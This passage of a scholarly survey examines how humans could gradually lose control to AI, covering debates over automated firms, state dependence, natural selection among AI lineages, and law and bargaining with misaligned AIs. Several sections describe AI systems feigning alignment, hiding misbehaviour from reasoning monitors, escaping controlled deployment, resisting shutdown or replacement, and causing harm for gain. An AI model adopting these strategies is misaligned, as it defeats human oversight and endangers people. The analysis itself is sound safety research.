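or very roughly 10^(−43). To see what this could mean, suppose that an automated company makes a million decisions and that its owners would accept each one with a probability of 99.99 per cent. The chance that they would accept all of them is then practically zero. This assumes that the failures are independent. If they all had a single cause, so that either every decision was acceptable or none was, the chance would still be 99.99 per cent.

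The calculation also gives the chance that every decision is acceptable, which is a stricter standard than owners need. Most bad decisions do limited harm, and owners can reverse many of them. The chance that a thousand decisions in a row are all acceptable is about 90 per cent, so a board that checked after every thousand would usually find nothing wrong, and could often repair the damage when it found a bad decision. Small errors are dangerous if nobody corrects them and they mostly push in the same direction. Critch's case therefore depends more on his claim that boards would stop checking than on the arithmetic.

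Christiano also doubted that competition would put humane owners at much of a disadvantage. He estimated that someone who saves 95 per cent of their income, when the average is 99 per cent, would see their share fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to savings, the loss is smaller, about 31 per cent. Critch agreed with Shulman that supporting humanity would cost very little in the long run, but he thought humane owners could lose quickly at the start.

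In Critch's example, two countries want to preserve human values. A business culture focused only on growth emerges in one of them, too gradually to alarm either government. Its companies do well, and others can keep up most easily by copying them or investing in them. These companies then find more and more partners with the same simple aim, which may help them cooperate better than agents whose aims are varied and hard to express.

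Christiano asked for a concrete case of such cooperation. An American manufacturer that gave its best methods to a Chinese one would raise total production but lose money, and competition would drive it out of business. Critch answered that two companies could agree to charge each other less if both gained by it. Companies that care about people could make the same agreement, so this doesn't explain why companies that don't care would cooperate better. The exchange ended without resolving the question.

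Shulman argued that governments could stop unregulated automation from killing everyone. A few large countries account for much of the world's output, and they have regulated companies and invaded small states for reasons far less serious than extinction. Honest AI advisers would warn these countries' leaders if they and their families were about to die along with everyone else. The governments are few enough to strike a bargain and rich enough to pay for it. He conceded that the United States and China might still wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, but he thought they probably wouldn't. He believed that aligning each AI reasonably well with its user would remove most of the danger.

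Critch conceded that the story describes a failure to bargain and said he should have made this clearer. He also agreed that better alignment would help and that cooperation alone would not be enough. Christiano conceded that an aligned AI is not automatically good at bargaining, that competition makes companies produce and reinvest a great deal, and that war or insecure property could ruin people. Kosoy wanted more research on whether alignment would solve the problem of cooperation. Critch and Christiano still disagreed about what a new researcher should work on. Critch thought that companies would pay for alignment research anyway, because they want products that do as they are told, but would neglect research on ways for many AIs and many owners to reach agreements. Christiano thought that work on alignment was still the easiest way to reduce the risk.

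Another participant suggested that Critch and Christiano imagined the meetings between the AI and its board differently. In Critch's picture, the meetings stay fairly easy, but even a short delay is too expensive. Christiano may have expected supervision to become much harder as AIs became more capable, so that directors wouldn't know what they were approving no matter how many meetings they held.

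Christiano has the stronger argument about owners. Shareholders who are about to starve will want their companies to grow food, and a company that ignores them is not aligned with them in any useful sense. But this protects only people who own shares. An aligned company has no duty to a former employee who owns none, and because a small part of the population owns most shares, companies perfectly aligned with their owners could still leave most people dependent on the generosity of a few or on the state.

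Specialists did not agree on how likely such scenarios were. In August 2020 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent a questionnaire to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. The survey, published in June 2021, asked them to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to judge which of several scenarios had led to it. The scenarios included takeover by one superintelligence, war, misuse and a story by Christiano in which society slowly loses control because AI pursues whatever is easy to measure. The respondents disagreed considerably about which was most likely, and most were very unsure of their own answers. They replied before Critch published his production web story, so the survey does not show what they thought of it.

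Critch's estimates, none based on a calculation, put the risk higher for many agents than for one. In the 2021 comments he gave a chance of at least 10 per cent that competing cultures would relax their control over AI until humanity died out this century, and a chance of at most about 3 per cent that a single system would take over. Kulveit and colleagues report that by 2024 he gave a 50 per cent chance that humanity would gradually cede the Earth to AI and die out as a result.

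### States and culture

Former employees who own no shares can still vote, so their welfare would depend largely on whether states kept looking after their citizens. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues argue that this support is much less secure than it seems. Institutions serve people partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, shopping, striking and boycotting, and partly because institutions can't function without people. The second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy, a state or a culture that didn't need people.

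States have needed people's work, taxes and consent. A government that wants skilled workers has to build schools, and one that wants a motivated army may have to offer its soldiers political rights. In South Korea and Taiwan, authoritarian governments invested in education and the rule of law, and both countries became democracies about two generations later.

Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken each of these ties. Suppose a government raises 80 per cent of its revenue from taxes on people's work. A general strike that halves this work costs the government 40 per cent of its revenue. If automated companies pay 95 per cent of all taxes, the same strike costs it 2.5 per cent. Automated police would never turn against the government, and they might be able to predict a protest before it began. AI systems might also draft laws so complicated that citizens could not understand them without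 asking another AI. Elections could continue, with politicians formally in charge of decisions they could no longer understand.

The nearest existing examples are rentier states, which get their revenue from oil or other natural resources instead of from taxing their citizens. Their rulers can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and citizens who pay little tax have less reason to take part in politics. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can outlast a government's dependence on its taxpayers. Norway's government still needed its citizens as workers, officials and soldiers, however.

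Culture has also depended on people, because ideas needed people to spread them. Some ideas spread because they help those who hold them, as a good recipe or a way of settling quarrels does, while others exploit human weaknesses. But an idea that did too much harm tended to disappear along with the communities that believed in it. If AI systems write, select and pass on most of what anyone reads, this limit no longer applies, and an ideology hostile to people could spread without human believers.

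Societies took decades to grow wary of spam, propaganda and addictive social media, and AI could produce new kinds of manipulation faster than people learn to recognise them. AI companions would be popular because they offer unlimited patience and affection, which few people can get from one another. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, links these personal effects to the larger scenario by suggesting that teams of people and AIs could outcompete people working alone, even if the teams' output no longer reflected human values.

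States regulate markets and public opinion influences states, so these institutions may keep one another in check. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the same connections can also carry harmful influence. For example, the tobacco industry spent decades using its profits to shape both the law and public attitudes to smoking. An automated industry would have more money and more skilful persuaders.

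A remedy in one area may also weaken people's position in another. If wages disappear and the state pays everyone an income, people stop depending on companies but depend completely on a state that no longer needs them. This is a problem for Moravec's pensions, which rely on voters' power to keep the payments coming. If the state protects people from manipulation by deciding what AI may publish, it gains power over what they believe. More direct democracy would make the state more responsive to its citizens, but also to whoever could sway their opinions.

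The argument gives a reason to doubt Shulman's confidence in governments. Honest advisers would tell a president that humanity was about to die, but they might say less about a reform that saves money, leaves nearly everyone better off this year and makes the government slightly less dependent on its citizens. An AI that serves a finance ministry faithfully may recommend many such reforms. None would be an emergency, but each would leave citizens with less power to resist the next.

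Companies and workers may speed up automation just by expecting it. A student who thinks AI will soon do accountants' jobs has little reason to become an accountant, and a company that expects the same has little reason to train her. Fewer people then have the skills, which makes automation more necessary. Kulveit and colleagues also note that companies that employ people must follow safety rules and pay minimum wages and social insurance, but face few comparable costs when they use AI.

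The paper suggests requiring human oversight of important decisions, limiting what AI systems may own, and taxing the income that AI generates to pay for human participation. AI delegates could represent people in negotiations that move too fast for humans. But the more profit companies lose by obeying a restriction, the more they gain by evading it. Countries that accept the lost profit may also fall behind others, as with Bostrom's tax. The paper therefore treats limits on AI mostly as a way to gain time.

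### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways in which a loss of influence leads to further losses, but hardly any in which it provokes resistance. In their scenario, people look on as they lose control of their institutions, and AI spreads in much the same way everywhere. Jedlička thinks the scenario omits the mechanisms by which people interpret a new technology, organise against it and change its course.

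Workers have resisted automation many times. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. Resistance to AI has already included hunger strikes, attempts to corrupt training data, and the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023, in which the union demanded rules on the use of AI. The workers now under threat are often highly educated professionals, who may be better at organising than farm labourers were. Jedlička imagines two hostile camps forming, one of people whose income depends on AI, perhaps joined by people who have grown fond of their AI companions, and the other of people who have lost work or independence.

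He calls the most dramatic possibility a "social singularity", a point at which fear or hope about advanced AI becomes strong enough to change how AI develops before the technology arrives. In a similar way, a rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail. But people who believe they are about to lose control to AI may act in time to prevent it.

The objection exposes a serious weakness in any forecast that simply extends current trends, but it is less clear that resistance would succeed. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived, and that a failed revolt can strengthen its target. He also allows that events might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before any upheaval. *Gradual Disempowerment* partly answers the objection by predicting that automated surveillance and policing will make revolt much harder, though Jedlička thinks it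 passes over the conflict too quickly.

Whether resistance succeeds may depend on timing. The Hollywood writers could stop production because the studios still needed their scripts. Strikes, tax revolts and mutinies work by withdrawing something the other side needs, and AI would gradually make each less effective. Resistance therefore has the best chance while most people still have jobs, but that is also when they have the least reason to revolt. A sudden wave of layoffs would be painful, but it might give people a reason to resist while they still had some leverage, which a slow decline in employment with rising incomes might not.

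Jedlička also expects countries to follow different paths. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party could restrain AI companies if it chose to. This makes it less likely that people would lose influence everywhere at the same pace. But such differences also drive one version of Critch's story, in which strict countries lose ground to lax ones. They protect people only if the countries that keep people involved can remain secure without growing as fast as the others.

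*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026), published before Jedlička's critique, is more pessimistic about institutions. It describes governments that use AI to respond to whatever crisis attracts the most attention. They neglect slower problems, skilled staff leave, and after enough crises nobody has the expertise to challenge the AI's recommendations. In a computer simulation of this process, people's ability to govern declines beyond recovery in 15 to 20 years. Giving citizens ways to contest decisions and reserving attention for important problems delays this to 25 to 35 years but does not prevent it. These simulated figures are weak evidence about real societies. Sahoo proposes making government deliberately less efficient by protecting budgets for long-term work and always leaving some decisions to people, even when they are slower.

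*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that even a single AI with no rivals, and with the correct goal of promoting people's welfare, could have good reason to bring about the same result. People's power to overrule the AI gets in the way of its plans, and under a goal defined by welfare, the loss of that power may count as only a small harm. People would keep their formal authority, but using it would no longer change anything. If this is right, ending the race between companies and between states would not be enough to keep people in control. Keeping control would also require AI systems that treat people's power to overrule them as valuable in itself.

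## Natural selection among AI systems, from 2023

AI systems that valued people's power to overrule them would still have to compete with systems that did not. Natural selection can spread a trait that no designer or customer wanted, and since 2023 researchers have disagreed about whether it will do so among AI systems.

In 1970, the biologist Richard Lewontin stated three conditions for evolution by natural selection. Individuals must vary, they must resemble the ones they come from, and some variants must leave more successors than others. These conditions don't require genes, so they can also hold for languages, companies and software.

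AI models meet all three conditions for natural selection, even if they don't want to reproduce. They vary because developers train them on different data by different methods, and customers then adapt them to different jobs. They inherit traits because a company usually builds a new model from the code, data and methods of its last one. Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, also passes on habits. Models differ in reproduction because revenue from a popular model pays for more copies of it, investors fund its successor and other developers imitate it, while companies soon switch off models nobody uses.

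Small advantages add up over many generations. If a variant starts as 1 per cent of all copies and multiplies 10 per cent faster than the rest in each generation, it makes up more than half after fifty generations. Fifty human generations take well over a thousand years. Lo and Zhao, whose model appears below, count one cycle of training and deployment as an AI generation and estimate that it takes three months to a year. Fifty AI generations would then take about 12 to 50 years.

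### Why selection might favour selfish AI

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) based an argument about catastrophe on these conditions. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, first argued that competition between companies and between armies may be strong enough that selection, rather than the designers' intentions, determines which AI agents spread. He then argued that selection usually favours selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others.

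Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when it expects to go undetected. It may seldom do so, but when it does, it makes more money, and other companies copy the agent. Being hard to switch off also helps a system survive. A system that an office can remove in an afternoon is less likely to be running next year than one that handles the payroll, the passwords and the suppliers. A third advantage is seeming useful. People reward a model for answers they believe to be right, which also rewards it for telling them what they already think.

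Animals often help each other, so selection does not always produce selfishness. Hendrycks considered the usual explanations for this help and concluded that they would lead AIs to help other AIs rather than people. Animals return favours only to partners with something to offer, and AIs may gain as little from cooperating with people as people do from cooperating with ravens. Animals help relatives because relatives carry the same genes, but people are much more closely related to cows than to any AI, and that has done little to protect cows from people. Cooperative groups can defeat uncooperative ones, but once people slow a group down, a group made up only of AIs will do better. Moral reasoning would protect people only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for people, and AIs choose to act on them. Hendrycks thought it would be foolish to rely on all three.

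This argument does not assume that an AI plans to take over, but it uses the word "selfish" very broadly. Hendrycks counts an AI that automates a job as selfish towards the worker who loses it, even if the AI has no idea what a human being is. A power loom would also be selfish under this definition. AI that is selfish in this sense is nearly certain to spread, but the catastrophe depends on agents that resist control or take resources people need, and showing that those agents would succeed requires separate evidence.

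The economist Tyler Cowen complained in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (Marginal Revolution, 2023) that Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80 per cent without a formal model. Cowen wanted a model to reflect that people, at least at first, will reproduce the AIs that please them. Most employers do not look for ruthlessness when they hire people, though some customers may want a ruthless assistant. Employers could also write contracts that reward an AI for good work and stop investing in AIs that shirk.

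### Dogs and their breeders

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich develop this objection at length in *The Selfish Machine?*. Dogs, they argue, meet Lewontin's conditions as fully as wolves do. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. But for thousands of years people killed dogs that bit them, or kept them from breeding, so obedience spread. Meeting the three conditions therefore doesn't show whether selection will produce selfishness, which depends on who controls reproduction and what they select for. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of showing that AI meets the minimal conditions and then drawing conclusions that hold only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses. Developers decided what to build and release after GPT-4; GPT-5 did not emerge from GPT-4 spreading slightly different copies of itself across the internet.

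Domesticated AI could still be dangerous. Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI to kill. Hendrycks had also anticipated the objection in an appendix, where he replied that breeders compete too. A developer may prefer a cautious system and still release a bold one, because customers will otherwise buy a bold one elsewhere. If competition determines what the breeder selects, it makes little difference that a person approves the choice.

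Boudry and Friederich answer that competition has often made dangerous technology safer. Airlines compete on their safety records. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing revealed serious security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although critics had expected competing operators to cut corners. These cases show that competition can reward safety when customers, courts and regulators demand it, but they are favourable cases. A plane crash is public, kills the airline's own customers and usually has a cause that investigators can find. If people gradually lose influence to AI, much of the harm will fall on people who never bought the product, and no single company will have caused it. Pollution is a closer comparison, and competition did not reduce it until laws made polluting expensive.

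Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI has far more uses than a reactor, which makes it harder for regulators to list what could go wrong, and that engineers understand AI less well than reactors. But breeders managed for thousands of years without knowing how inheritance works, although they sometimes produced poisonous potatoes.

A clever AI might also work out what the people selecting it are looking for and hide its real aims. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI with something to hide must already be selfish, so deception cannot explain how it became selfish. Their reply works against deliberate scheming but less well against flattery, which can spread without any motive if people keep choosing the model that agrees with them.

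Boudry and Friederich accept Hendrycks's conclusion for AI systems that copy themselves without supervision, vary and compete for computing power. Such systems would be under blind selection, like animals that escape, choose their own mates and become feral. Even then, Boudry and Friederich suspect that very intelligent systems would plan their own evolution. Planning would not necessarily end the danger, because several AIs that each designed their own successors would still compete with one another, as rival breeders do.

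Biologists have since asked how close such a state is. In *Evolvable AI*, posted by The Living Library, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. AI could evolve much faster than animals because it can pass on what it has learned and improve itself by design. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the three want human control over AI reproduction to be centralised and absolute. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry accepted the distinction but thought they overstated how near the danger is. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, appealed to the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty does not justify delaying affordable protection against irreversible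 harm. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, observed that regulators cannot act on the distinction until someone can measure when a system has moved from one scenario to the other.

### AIs that design their successors

The formal models Cowen had asked for appeared in 2026. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) considers AIs that design the next generation. An AI with many immediate successors may still lose in the long run if those successors are poor designers. Suppose one AI produces three successors that each produce one, while another produces two that each produce two. The first AI leads by three to two after one generation but trails by three to four after two. Long-run success depends on the *lineage exponent*, the long-run growth factor per generation of an AI's whole line of descent. Judging from these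 two generations alone, it is about 1.7 for the first AI and 2 for the second.

Without further assumptions, evolution of this kind may reduce AIs' fitness, the number of successors they leave, to zero. Fitness rises to the highest reachable level if it has an upper limit and every AI has some chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself, which preserves good designs. Usefulness to people also rises if it is correlated with fitness and there is a limit to the harm an AI can do. Without that limit, catastrophe remains possible even at maximum fitness.

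One result relevant to the dispute about breeding is that evolution produces both usefulness and deception if an AI's fitness is the sum of what it gains from each. Customers would then get AIs that both help and mislead them, which is more believable than either pure service or pure selfishness. Harris suggests letting AIs reproduce according to their results on well-defined computing tasks, because human judges can be fooled. That might work in a laboratory, but in a market customers decide which systems spread, and few of them want only things that a computer can score.

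### Helpfulness as insurance

In Lo and Zhao's model, AI systems' dependence on people, which Butler counted on, is not enough for selection to favour kindness. If one family of AI systems uses its own resources to provide free health care, and a healthier population builds more data centres, competing families that did nothing can use the data centres too. For helpfulness to spread, people must reward the helpful families specifically.

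A lineage is one of the model's families of AI copies, which share software and can all fail together. In each cycle, a copy either invests everything it earns in making more copies or gives up a fraction *c* of its growth to provide a service to people. Lo and Zhao call the first kind of copy self-directed and the second aligned. With probability *p*, the whole lineage fails. People then restore an aligned copy with probability *s* and a self-directed copy with probability 1 − *s*. If a share *f* of the copies is aligned, the lineage's long-run growth rate per cycle is

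*growth = p × log[(1 − s)H + A + f(2s − 1)H] + (1 − p) × log[m(1 − cf)]*

Here *m* is the number of copies that one self-directed copy becomes in a normal cycle. After a failure, each copy becomes *A* copies through the lineage's own repairs, plus *H* more if people restore it. The first half of the formula covers failures, when aligned copies do better, and the second half covers normal cycles, when they do worse. The formula uses logarithms because growth compounds. A lineage that doubles in each of nine cycles and falls to zero in the tenth has an average growth factor of 1.8 per cycle, but no members left.

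Suppose that failures come once in fifty cycles (*p* = 0.02), that providing the service slows a copy's growth by a tenth (*c* = 0.10), that people never make mistakes and that the lineage cannot repair itself. A lineage with no aligned copies dies out at the first failure. A fully aligned lineage gets through failures well but grows 10 per cent more slowly the rest of the time. Competition favours only as many aligned copies as the risk justifies, which here is 20 per cent. A lineage with that share gives up only 2 per cent of its normal growth, and a fifth of its copies qualify for help after a failure. After a hundred cycles it will typically be about 170 times as large as a fully aligned lineage that started at the same size.

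The share that grows fastest is

*best share = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(A/H)/(2s − 1)*

or zero if this comes out negative. The second term represents people's mistakes, which give self-directed copies some of the insurance free. The third represents self-repair, which makes the insurance less necessary. If people are right 95 per cent of the time, the best share in the example falls from 20 to about 15 per cent. If the lineage can also restore a tenth as many copies as people can, it falls below 4 per cent.

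Competition favours some alignment only if

*s > [(1 − p)c(1 + A/H) + p] / [(1 − p)c + 2p]*

or equivalently, when people do better than choose at random, if

*A/H < (2s − 1)p / [(1 − p)c] − (1 − s)*

In the example, people must be right more than about 86 per cent of the time even if the lineage cannot repair itself. If it can restore at least about a fifth as many copies as people can, no accuracy is high enough. Both requirements become stricter if failures are rarer or the service is more expensive.

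People could also reward aligned copies in normal cycles. If the reward, multiplied by 2*s* − 1, is at least as large as the cost *c*, competition favours a lineage in which every copy is aligned. With 95 per cent accuracy and a cost of 10 per cent, a reward worth about 11 per cent of normal growth would be enough. This is the most hopeful result in the paper, and it supports Cowen's point about customers. But ordinary sales are not enough, because self-directed copies also earn revenue, so somebody has to pay extra for the service to people.

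### How the protection fails

A lineage can give up growth to repair itself instead of to serve people. Suppose failures come once in twenty cycles, serving people still reduces a copy's growth by 10 per cent, and people are right 95 per cent of the time. About 45 per cent of the copies are then aligned, which reduces the lineage's growth by about 4.5 per cent. If self-repair comes to offer slightly more protection than human help for the same loss of growth, the aligned share drops to zero. The lineage still gives up about 4.5 per cent of its growth to protect itself against failures, but now through its own repair systems. A small technical improvement could therefore end the lineage's service to people suddenly, with little decline beforehand to warn them.

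Alignment can also disappear without any technical improvement. If people can restore only a fixed number of copies, each copy's share of their help shrinks as the AI population grows. In the first example, with perfect accuracy, suppose a lineage can restore 5 per cent as many copies as people can. Once the population has slightly more than quadrupled, human help per copy has fallen so far that the lineage's figure passes 20 per cent, and competition no longer favours any alignment. The loss is permanent if AI can keep growing without human help. Otherwise, failures keep cutting the population back, and alignment may return. This mechanism applies to scarce help such as replacement hardware, but not to a software patch, which can repair every copy.

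People may also stop checking which AI systems have really helped, because checking takes time and money while everyone enjoys the benefits of better-behaved AI. In the model, people who check lose ground to people who don't, unless checkers keep enough of the benefit for themselves and enough people are already checking. In the first example, if checkers never make mistakes and everyone else chooses at random, checkers must make more than 71 per cent of the decisions before any degree of alignment gives an AI system an advantage. Below that level, a single person gains nothing by checking. Lo and Zhao treat checking as a trait that passes from one human generation to the next, which probably makes the problem look harder than it is. A government can tax everyone and hire inspectors, as it does for food and bridges, provided it still answers to its citizens.

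Punishment is an alternative to help. People currently decide which systems to deploy and fund, so they can hold back those that seem self-directed. But a system can avoid the penalty by behaving well, pretending to, or spreading through channels people don't control. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, good behaviour reduces a system's growth by 10 per cent, pretence by 15 per cent and escape by 20 per cent, and people misjudge one system in ten. Good behaviour then does best only if the penalty removes between about 12 and 56 per cent of a system's growth. A weaker penalty isn't worth avoiding, while a stronger one makes pretending the better strategy because well-behaved systems lose too much when people misjudge them. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, in which strong penalties for misbehaviour visible in a model's reasoning led it to hide the misbehaviour.

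To make a credible threat to withhold AI, people also need to be able to manage without it for a time. In another part of the paper, keeping this independence reduces people's reproduction by 30 per cent in normal times, and fifty AI generations fit into one human generation. If AI fails once in a hundred of its generations, selection favours full independence. If it fails once in five hundred, the favoured share falls to about a third. More reliable AI would therefore leave people less able to control it.

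If people lose control and stop favouring helpful systems, alignment can disappear quickly. If alignment puts systems at a 5 per cent disadvantage, the ratio of fully aligned to self-directed copies falls by more than nine tenths in one human generation. The change is much slower if people still favour helpful systems to some extent. In three simulated cases, at least 87 per cent of AI behaviour was still aligned on average in the first human generation after control ended, so people could live their whole lives among mostly helpful systems before that helpfulness declined. The aligned share then took between 12 and 45 human generations to settle at its long-run level, which was only 20 per cent in one case.

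### Enough alignment to survive

The amount of alignment that is best for AI may be too little for people. In the model, aligned activity makes the human population grow faster and self-directed activity makes it grow more slowly. Both effects strengthen as AI becomes more numerous relative to people. If there is no limit to this strengthening, people need

*required share = harm / (harm + benefit)*

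where harm and benefit are the effects of one unit of each activity. If the benefit is twice the harm, at least a third of AI activity must be aligned. In the first example, the best share for AI is at most a fifth. Once AI can repair itself well enough to outgrow people without their help, the human population shrinks towards zero, even if a tenth of all AI activity is still devoted to people's welfare.

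The result can depend on luck. A larger human population can repair more, which makes helping people more valuable to AI, so people benefit further. A shrinking population sets off the same process in reverse. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations that differed only in when failures happened, and people reached the safe path within ten human generations in 52 per cent of them. In one run that ended well, AI had five failures in the first human generation, which slowed its growth and gave people time, compared with only one in a run that ended badly.

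To test how much the result depends on the values chosen, Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations from ranges they considered illustrative, assuming no rewards and no self-repair. Competition produced enough alignment for people in 2.4 per cent of them. With a reward of 20 per cent of normal growth, the figure was 36 per cent. With more favourable ranges for all of failures, accuracy, cost and the required share, it was 99.7 per cent. These figures are not probabilities of survival, because nobody has measured the quantities involved. The frequency of failures is especially uncertain, because no AI lineage has ever suffered a failure that wiped out every copy people did not restore.

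The most pessimistic result also depends on the assumption that self-directed AI harms people, and harms them more as it multiplies. Given that assumption, human decline follows almost automatically once AI grows faster than the human population and helps people too little. Competition for land and energy could plausibly cause such harm, but the model doesn't include land, energy or prices. If self-directed AI mostly left people alone, or expanded into space, the same lack of alignment might do them very little harm.

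Insurance through a mixed population also requires copies to act independently. If all copies in a lineage behave alike in each cycle, the lineage cannot keep a fifth of them helpful, and competition favours either complete alignment or none. In the first example, with no self-repair, complete alignment then wins only if people are right more than 99.4 per cent of the time. Copies of one model often behave alike, so this may be the more realistic case.

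Finally, the AI systems in the model don't plan ahead. A system that did might keep a good record so that people would help it after a failure, then stop behaving well once it could do its own repairs.

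## Whether bargaining, property and law could protect people among stronger agents

An AI that no longer needs people might still leave them alone if harming them were illegal and other agents enforced the law. *Prefer Law to Values* (Hanson, 2009) argues that people should worry less about whether future machines share their values and more about whether everyone accepts the same law. It compares living among vastly more capable robots to retiring in a foreign country. A retiree there has few skills to sell and needn't care much what the locals believe, as long as they respect property. If the robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law that protects people, people could live comfortably on their savings.

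His follow-up, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, recommends that people and machines live intermingled, so that alliances form around shared interests. A person and an AI who own shares in the same company, for example, would both lose if the courts stopped protecting its shareholders.

The law restrains a stronger agent only if the agent would lose more than it gains by breaking it. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a post by Katja Grace, begins with an agent that is able to take someone's property. The agent will do so if the property is worth more to it than the cost of taking it plus the value of what the owner would have produced. Suppose a field is worth 100 to an AI, the farmer's crops are worth 20 to it, and seizing the field costs 30. The AI gains by seizing the field, but if legal penalties raise the cost to 90, it does better to buy the crops. Grace had doubted that law could restrain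 AI much more powerful than people, but she changed her mind somewhat.

The law would also have to last. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, point out that if wars, revolutions and expropriations continue at their usual rate but on digital timescales, a human would have to survive an implausible number of them. Suppose a society that had one such upheaval a century speeds up a hundredfold, so that it has one a year. Someone with a 95 per cent chance of keeping their property through each upheaval would have less than a 2 per cent chance of still owning it after eighty years. People living like the pensioners in Hanson's foreign country would therefore need institutions far more stable than any country has had so far.

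### Contracts with misaligned AIs

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes a set of laws. Today an AI is its developer's property. If its goals overlap with its owner's by 40 per cent and a replacement's would overlap by 80 per cent, the owner will replace it. An AI that foresees this has a strong reason to resist, and threats of punishment do little to deter it because it already expects to be switched off. The paper models the result as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best to attack whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked.

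A treaty between people and AIs would not prevent an attack, since nobody would be left to sue after a successful one. Giving AIs a legal right not to be switched off is also unconvincing, because they couldn't trust people to keep honouring it. Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and bring lawsuits, as corporations can. An AI could then trade a cancer cure for computing time, and a court could enforce the deal. Because each trade benefits both sides and both can expect more trades, continued peace can become worth more than victory.

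Trade does not guarantee peace in their model. Once trade is possible, each side prefers to cooperate if the other does, but still prefers to attack if it expects an attack. Salib and Goldstein hope that granting the rights would show that people intended to cooperate. They would not give AIs a right to copy or improve themselves freely, or to keep their activities private. They would attach duties to the rights, such as reporting how an AI uses its computing power. As a deterrent, people might keep the means to cripple the production of advanced chips, which would hurt AIs much more than people.

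*Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) supports the proposal with the example of an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. If it has roughly human abilities, stealing paperclips is a poor strategy, because people may catch it and switch it off. With a bank account, it can buy them instead. Barnett also argues that an AI that has stopped needing people has less reason to harm them, since satisfying them would take few resources.

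One reader replied that an AI that is allowed to own property will still look for ways to get more. If it expected to double its wealth when a pandemic killed its incompetent human business partners, it might well cause one, even with a 40 per cent chance of being caught. People could pay it not to, but that would be extortion, and it could demand more five minutes later. All the AIs together could make the same kind of threat. As they grew stronger, the "agreement" they offered would get worse, until people could choose only between a painful and a painless death.

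Barnett answered that people seldom plot against each other because society punishes plotting, which makes it unlikely to pay. If that is right, strong institutions could restrain AIs too. The reader thought that most people behave well because they badly want to fit in, and that AIs may not share this desire. On that view, existing laws work partly because few people spend their days looking for ways around them, and they would be much weaker against agents that did.

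Salib and Goldstein think rights would not restrain the most capable AIs, because these could defeat people with almost no risk or loss to themselves and would gain nothing from trading with them. Whether or not people grant such systems rights, they write, "We are dead either way." But they expect trade to remain worthwhile long after AI surpasses people at everything, because of comparative advantage. An AI whose goal is to discover prime numbers and which is short of chips may pay people to look after its servers, so that it can use all its computing power for mathematics. Like Smith's version, this argument fails if the AI is short of energy, which people also need.

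They also argue that rights would usually reduce the danger, since conflict is practically certain without them and rights can at worst delay it. This argument is less persuasive if people have other ways to control moderately capable AIs, because letting those AIs accumulate property might give them the means to become AIs that no longer need to trade. They could also use their property to legally outbid people for land and energy.

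### What people could demand

Peace could therefore leave people worse off than they were before AI. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) uses bargaining theory to compare the two situations. A bargain guarantees each side only its disagreement point, which is what it would get without an agreement. For example, a shopkeeper who pays protection money is better off than if his shop burned down, but worse off than if he had never met the gangster.

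In the model, people and an AI divide all resources between them. If people receive a share *x*, their welfare is

*human welfare = 1 − e^(−s × x)*

where *s* is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, people have everything and *s* is 1, so their welfare is about 0.63. The AI's payoff is

*AI's payoff = (1 − α) × goal output + α × human welfare*

Here α is the AI's alignment, from 0 for complete indifference to people to 1 for caring only about people. The AI's goal output is its capability, κ, multiplied by the share of resources it keeps. If people receive too little to keep working and maintaining the infrastructure, this output is also multiplied by θ. θ measures the AI's independence, from 0 if it can produce nothing without people to 1 if it can produce just as much without them.

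People are as well off as before when *s* × *x* = 1. If AI makes resources five times as productive for them, they need a fifth of all resources. An AI that does not care about people will concede only a share smaller than

*limit = (1 − θ) + γ*

where γ is the damage people could do to the AI if bargaining failed, as a fraction of what it could produce with all resources. The first term is what the AI would lose without people's help, and the second is what it would lose in a conflict. Together they are people's leverage.

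If people can do no damage, an AI that is 70 per cent independent might concede up to 30 per cent of resources, which is more than the fifth people need. At 90 per cent independence, the limit falls to 10 per cent, and people end up worse off than before AI. If people could destroy 15 per cent of this AI's output, the limit would rise to 25 per cent, which is enough again. A fully independent AI will concede a fifth of resources only if it would lose more than a fifth of its output in a conflict.

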